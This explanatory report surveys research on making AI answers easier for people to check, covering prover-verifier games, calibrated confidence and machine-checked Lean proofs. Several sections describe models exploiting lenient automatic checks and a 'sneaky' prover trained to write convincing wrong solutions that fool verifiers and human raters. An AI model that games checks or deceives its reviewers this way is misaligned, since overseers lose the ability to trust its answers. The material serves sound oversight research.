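Even good automatic tests leave out much of what experts look for. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. According to The Decoder, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Not all of these rejections reflect faults in the AI's work, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged.

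The harm a faulty check does depends on the errors it makes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors in a reward are harmless or even helpful. But in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), small models learned to exploit checks that leaned towards acceptance. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models learn to exploit faulty checks. Its researchers varied the number of problems whose checks accepted the same wrong answer. Roughly, training reinforced that answer if it earned a reward more often than the model's answers did on average.

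Human raters probably make the more harmful kind of error, because many of them miss the same things, such as an omitted step or an invented statistic. A model can use the same trick on many questions. Automatic checks avoid this problem only where a program can recognise a right answer, which is rarely possible for medical or legal advice. None of the newer training experiments measured how many wrong answers people caught before and after training, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown.

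## Can models be trained to give answers that are cheap to check?

Models can be trained to give answers that are easy to check, at least on school mathematics, although the best-tested method makes their answers somewhat less accurate. Approval training rewards any answer a checker accepts, even if it is wrong. If developers know the right answers, they can instead reward a model only for right answers that the checker accepts, and use deliberately wrong answers to make the checker harder to fool.

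Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define checkability by two conditions:

- Completeness: the model gives a right solution to every problem, and the checker accepts it.
- Soundness: the checker rejects every wrong solution, even from a model of the same kind that is trying to mislead it.

Together, these conditions mean a false rejection rate of 0% and a detection rate of 100%, even against deliberate deception. Real models and people fall short of this, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for a low false rejection rate and a high detection rate.

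### The prover-verifier game

The training method uses two models. The prover, a large language model, writes solutions to mathematics problems. The verifier, a much smaller model trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the prover or short of time.

The training runs in rounds, and each round has two phases:

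1. The researchers train a new verifier on solutions with known answers, half of them right and half wrong, until it tends to score the right ones higher. In the first round, all the solutions come from the prover before any of this training. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They then train the prover against that verifier. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns the most for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.

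Each new verifier is trained on the tricks that fooled the last one, so the sneaky prover needs a new trick each round. In a problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that five times nine is 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and got 75 for the father's age.

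The reward depends on s, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch:

- If s is zero or negative, the reward is −1.
- If s is positive and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky), the reward is s.
- If s is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −s.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, with an average score of 1:

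| Solution | Verifier's score | s | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (wrong) | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 45 (right) | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 45 (right) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 75 (wrong) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets its lowest reward for the most convincing wrong solution. The third solution is correct but unconvincing, so its reward is no higher than that of the unconvincing wrong one. These rewards push the prover to write correct solutions that a weak checker can recognise.

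Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a tiny model could tell them apart. The researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the mistakes.

The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. In both cases the solutions were hard to read. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed this.

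### What happened when people checked the solutions

In the main human test, 75 contractors had up to 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. The solutions came from the untrained prover, the helpful prover after each round, and a model trained only to get the right answer. About half of the solutions from each source were wrong. The researchers had 15,983 judgements after dropping four contractors who did no better than chance.

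Training a model only for correctness made its solutions harder to judge. They grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors took longer to check them and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

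With checkability training, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the untrained prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. About half of the solutions were wrong, so contractors could not have become more accurate just by trusting solutions more. They must have become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. However, the researchers report only overall accuracy, not how often contractors caught wrong solutions or rejected right ones.

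That test covered the helpful prover's honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot study that gave ten contractors a minute per solution. They judged the sneaky solutions fairly accurately at first and less accurately in later rounds. If this result is real, the training also produced a model that got better at misleading people, even as the verifier became harder to fool.

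Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the whole decline, or practice could have made it look smaller than it was.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' checkable model at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that the checkable model kept half of the accuracy gained by training only for correctness, which would mean the model was about 40% accurate before either kind of training.

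A calculation shows how much this tax matters. Suppose that people misjudge 10% of the checkable model's solutions and 20% of the other model's, in line with the doubling of errors that OpenAI reports:

| Per 1,000 problems | Checkable model | Trained only for correctness | Checkable with no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Right solutions accepted | 540 | 640 | 720 |

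Under these assumptions, the checkable model's lower accuracy cancels the benefit of easier checking. People miss half as large a share of its mistakes, but it makes twice as many, so they accept the same number of wrong solutions from either model. They also accept fewer right solutions from the checkable model.

The comparison may overrate the model trained only for correctness. Contractors' judgement worsened most on the problems that model often got wrong, so they may miss more than 20% of its wrong solutions. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a model is trying to mislead people, which checkability training is partly meant to address.

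### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver only to get the right answer, then training a "translator" to turn the solver's work into a checkable solution with the same answer. As in the original game, a sneaky translator wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers, and a small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

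The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with a version of the original game was right only 22.3% of the time. It is uncertain how much of this gap came from the game training, because that model also had to write its solution without working through the problem first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

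They did not test whether people could check the translated solutions. In the samples they looked at, translation generally made the text shorter and more structured, but this doesn't show that readers would catch more mistakes.

Their method also has a weakness when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The translator must keep the solver's answer, so it has to justify a wrong one. The reward penalises translations that make a wrong answer convincing, but it penalises unconvincing ones more. An unconvincing translation always loses 2 points, while a convincing one loses points equal to its relative score, which cannot exceed about 1.7 with the four versions per problem used here.

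Training therefore rewards the translator for making wrong answers at least moderately convincing, and the verifier is the only safeguard against this. To a human reader, such a translation could resemble the one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment. People who were given those explanations missed most of the wrong answers.

### The price of a checkable format

Developers can also ask for an answer in a form that a computer can check, without any special training. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of doing this on 120 visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash either to draw the answer directly or to write a program that produces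 it. A computer can run the program on the example pairs to check whether it produces the right grids.

The model solved 93 puzzles when it drew the answer and at most 68 when it had to write a program. In a repeat with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap grew to more than 30 puzzles, so it may not disappear as models improve.

The check rejected almost no correct programs but accepted many wrong ones. In each run of 120 puzzles, at most two programs that failed the worked examples still gave the right answer. But the researchers obtained programs that passed the check for 106 puzzles and solved no more than 68, so for at least 38 puzzles they had a program that fitted every example but did not lead to a correct answer. This can happen because a few examples can fit several rules, just as a few simple tests can miss a silent defect in code.

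Being able to check programs also saved money. When the model stopped after finding two different programs that passed, it spent up to 38% less of its budget and solved about as many puzzles. When it stopped after the first, it spent 73% less but solved ten fewer puzzles. A model that only draws the answer has no such signal to stop. The study involved no human checkers, so it shows how a checkable format affects spending and the number of puzzles solved, but not whether it helps people catch mistakes.

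### Rewarding useful statements of confidence

An answer is also easier to check if it includes signs of when to be suspicious. Training on automatically checked answers can make those signs less reliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that such training improved models' performance but left them highly overconfident.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, rewarded a model according to how well its text helped a reader make predictions. The model writes a paragraph with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of…". A reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is

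log(probability the reader gave to the true answer)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's answer is right 60% of the time. If its wording leads readers to give that answer a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.67. If its wording leads them to give it a 95% chance, the average reward falls to −1.23, because readers are confident in the wrong answer 40% of the time. The model therefore earns the highest average reward when its wording conveys how likely its answer is to be right. Raters who prefer confident answers would push the model toward overconfident wording instead.

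Band and colleagues used a second model as the reader during training, then tested the trained model's paragraphs with people. Ideally they would have used the results of people's real decisions in training, but it is hard to trace how what someone learns from a text affects a later decision. People's predictions were better calibrated, and about as accurate, when they read the trained model's paragraphs rather than those of a model trained for factual accuracy. The researchers had told them to ignore what they already knew. The study does not report how often they caught mistakes.

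Another method's results let readers calculate a detection rate. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on the verdicts of a simulated listener. The listener had to judge responses to trivia questions by how confident they sounded, because the answer itself was blanked out. Training ranked accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good, rejecting a right answer as worse, and accepting a wrong answer as worst.

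Five people then accepted or rejected answers from the model before and after training. These are the results for questions whose answers they didn't know:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 of 42 (24%) | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| Right answers rejected | 6 of 37 (16%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Discrimination | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Response bias | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With the trained model, people caught more than twice as large a share of the wrong answers and rejected only slightly more of the right ones. The model hedged more when it was wrong and often sounded more certain when it was right. For example, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for the month of the attack, with 100% confidence.

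Some of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer. In automated tests, it declined 25% of questions, up from under 1% before training. If the rate was the same in the human test, the model declined in about 20 of the 78 replies, enough to account for all 14 extra rejections. That would still protect people from wrong answers, but it would not mean they had become better at noticing them.

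People may also respond poorly to well-calibrated confidence scores. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found that calibrating a model's scores brought non-experts' decisions closer to its predictions only when the scores were also adjusted for how people misjudge probabilities.

Readers interpret the same wording differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats perceived confidence as a range of interpretations instead of a single number. Its method improved on those that only change the prompt, but the paper describes calibration in language as largely unsolved.

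### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the most thorough form of checking. A formal proof is written entirely in a computer language such as Lean, and software confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. People once had to write such proofs by hand, and one on the packing of spheres took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, but nobody needs to read them all to know that it is valid.

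This comes close to perfect soundness, because the software rejects a faulty step however persuasive the writing is. A person mainly has to check that the computer proved the right statement.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a statement written in Lean can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but uses a type of number that includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it can't be proved because it is false. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, because its proof will pass Lean's check.

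A reader can also overestimate how much a formal proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, so the Lean code does not verify the conjecture itself.

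Even reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it could be proved, since an error in the definitions would probably have made that impossible.

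A formal proof also doesn't show that a written version of the argument is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match its written proof. The theorem is proved either way, but readers of the written version can't rely on Lean to have checked the argument they read.

Finally, people have to trust the software and whoever ran it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in a later version of Lean, that made Lean accept a bogus short proof. Running the check can also take more computing power than most readers have. Xena describes how an attempt to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal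 verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority".

No experiment seems to have measured how often mathematicians notice that a formal statement is wrong. Formal proof also works only for claims that someone can state precisely, which rules out most everyday questions, such as whether a rash is harmless.

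### Could a reward use measured detection rates?

In all the training methods described here, a model checked the answers during training, and people took part only afterwards, if at all. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, suggest that rewards could reflect how much effort an answer takes to check as well as whether it is correct, but they ran no experiment. A more direct approach would be to measure how often people catch a model's mistakes and train the model to raise that rate.

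The detection rate alone would be a bad target. Suppose a model makes 100 subtle mistakes and people catch 30 of them. If the model then replaces 100 of its right answers with obvious mistakes, and people catch 95 of those, the detection rate rises from 30% to 62.5%. But people now accept 75 wrong answers instead of 70.

A better reward would count accepted answers and penalise the wrong ones. If a is the share of answers that are right, F the false rejection rate and H the detection rate, the average reward per answer would be

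a × (1 − F) − L × (1 − a) × (1 − H)

Here L is the harm from accepting a wrong answer, relative to the benefit of accepting a right one. This formula subtracts the share of wrong answers that people accept, whereas the approval formula in the previous section adds it, so convincing mistakes would lower the reward instead of raising it. However, the developer has to know which answers are wrong.

To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 40%, researchers would need about 350 judgements of wrong answers for each version of the model. If 10% of the model's answers were wrong, people would have to judge about 3,500 answers per version, which would take 44 hours at 45 seconds each. That is practical for comparing a few versions, but training can involve scoring a million answers, which would take 12,500 hours at the same speed.

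Developers would probably have people judge a sample of answers and train a reward model on those judgments, but the main model could then learn to exploit the reward model. To limit this, people would have to judge new answers in every round, just as the prover-verifier game trains each new verifier on the latest misleading answers.

People's behaviour may also change while a model is being trained. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can adapt considerably to an AI's confidence signals with experience. A detection rate measured in the first week might therefore be out of date by the fourth. Researchers would need some participants who use the model for weeks, and others who see it for the first time in the final test.

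Qian and Ge recommend that tests of checking include planted flaws, natural mistakes and flawless work, with a fixed budget for checking and a count of false alarms. A study of training models with detection rates as the reward would need the same mix. Errors would need to be about as rare as in ordinary use, and checkers would not be told to look for them. The study should also include answers from a model trained to mislead people, presented in random order to avoid the problem in Kirchner and colleagues' pilot. To measure the legibility tax, it would need a comparison model trained for correctness alone with the same amount of computing.
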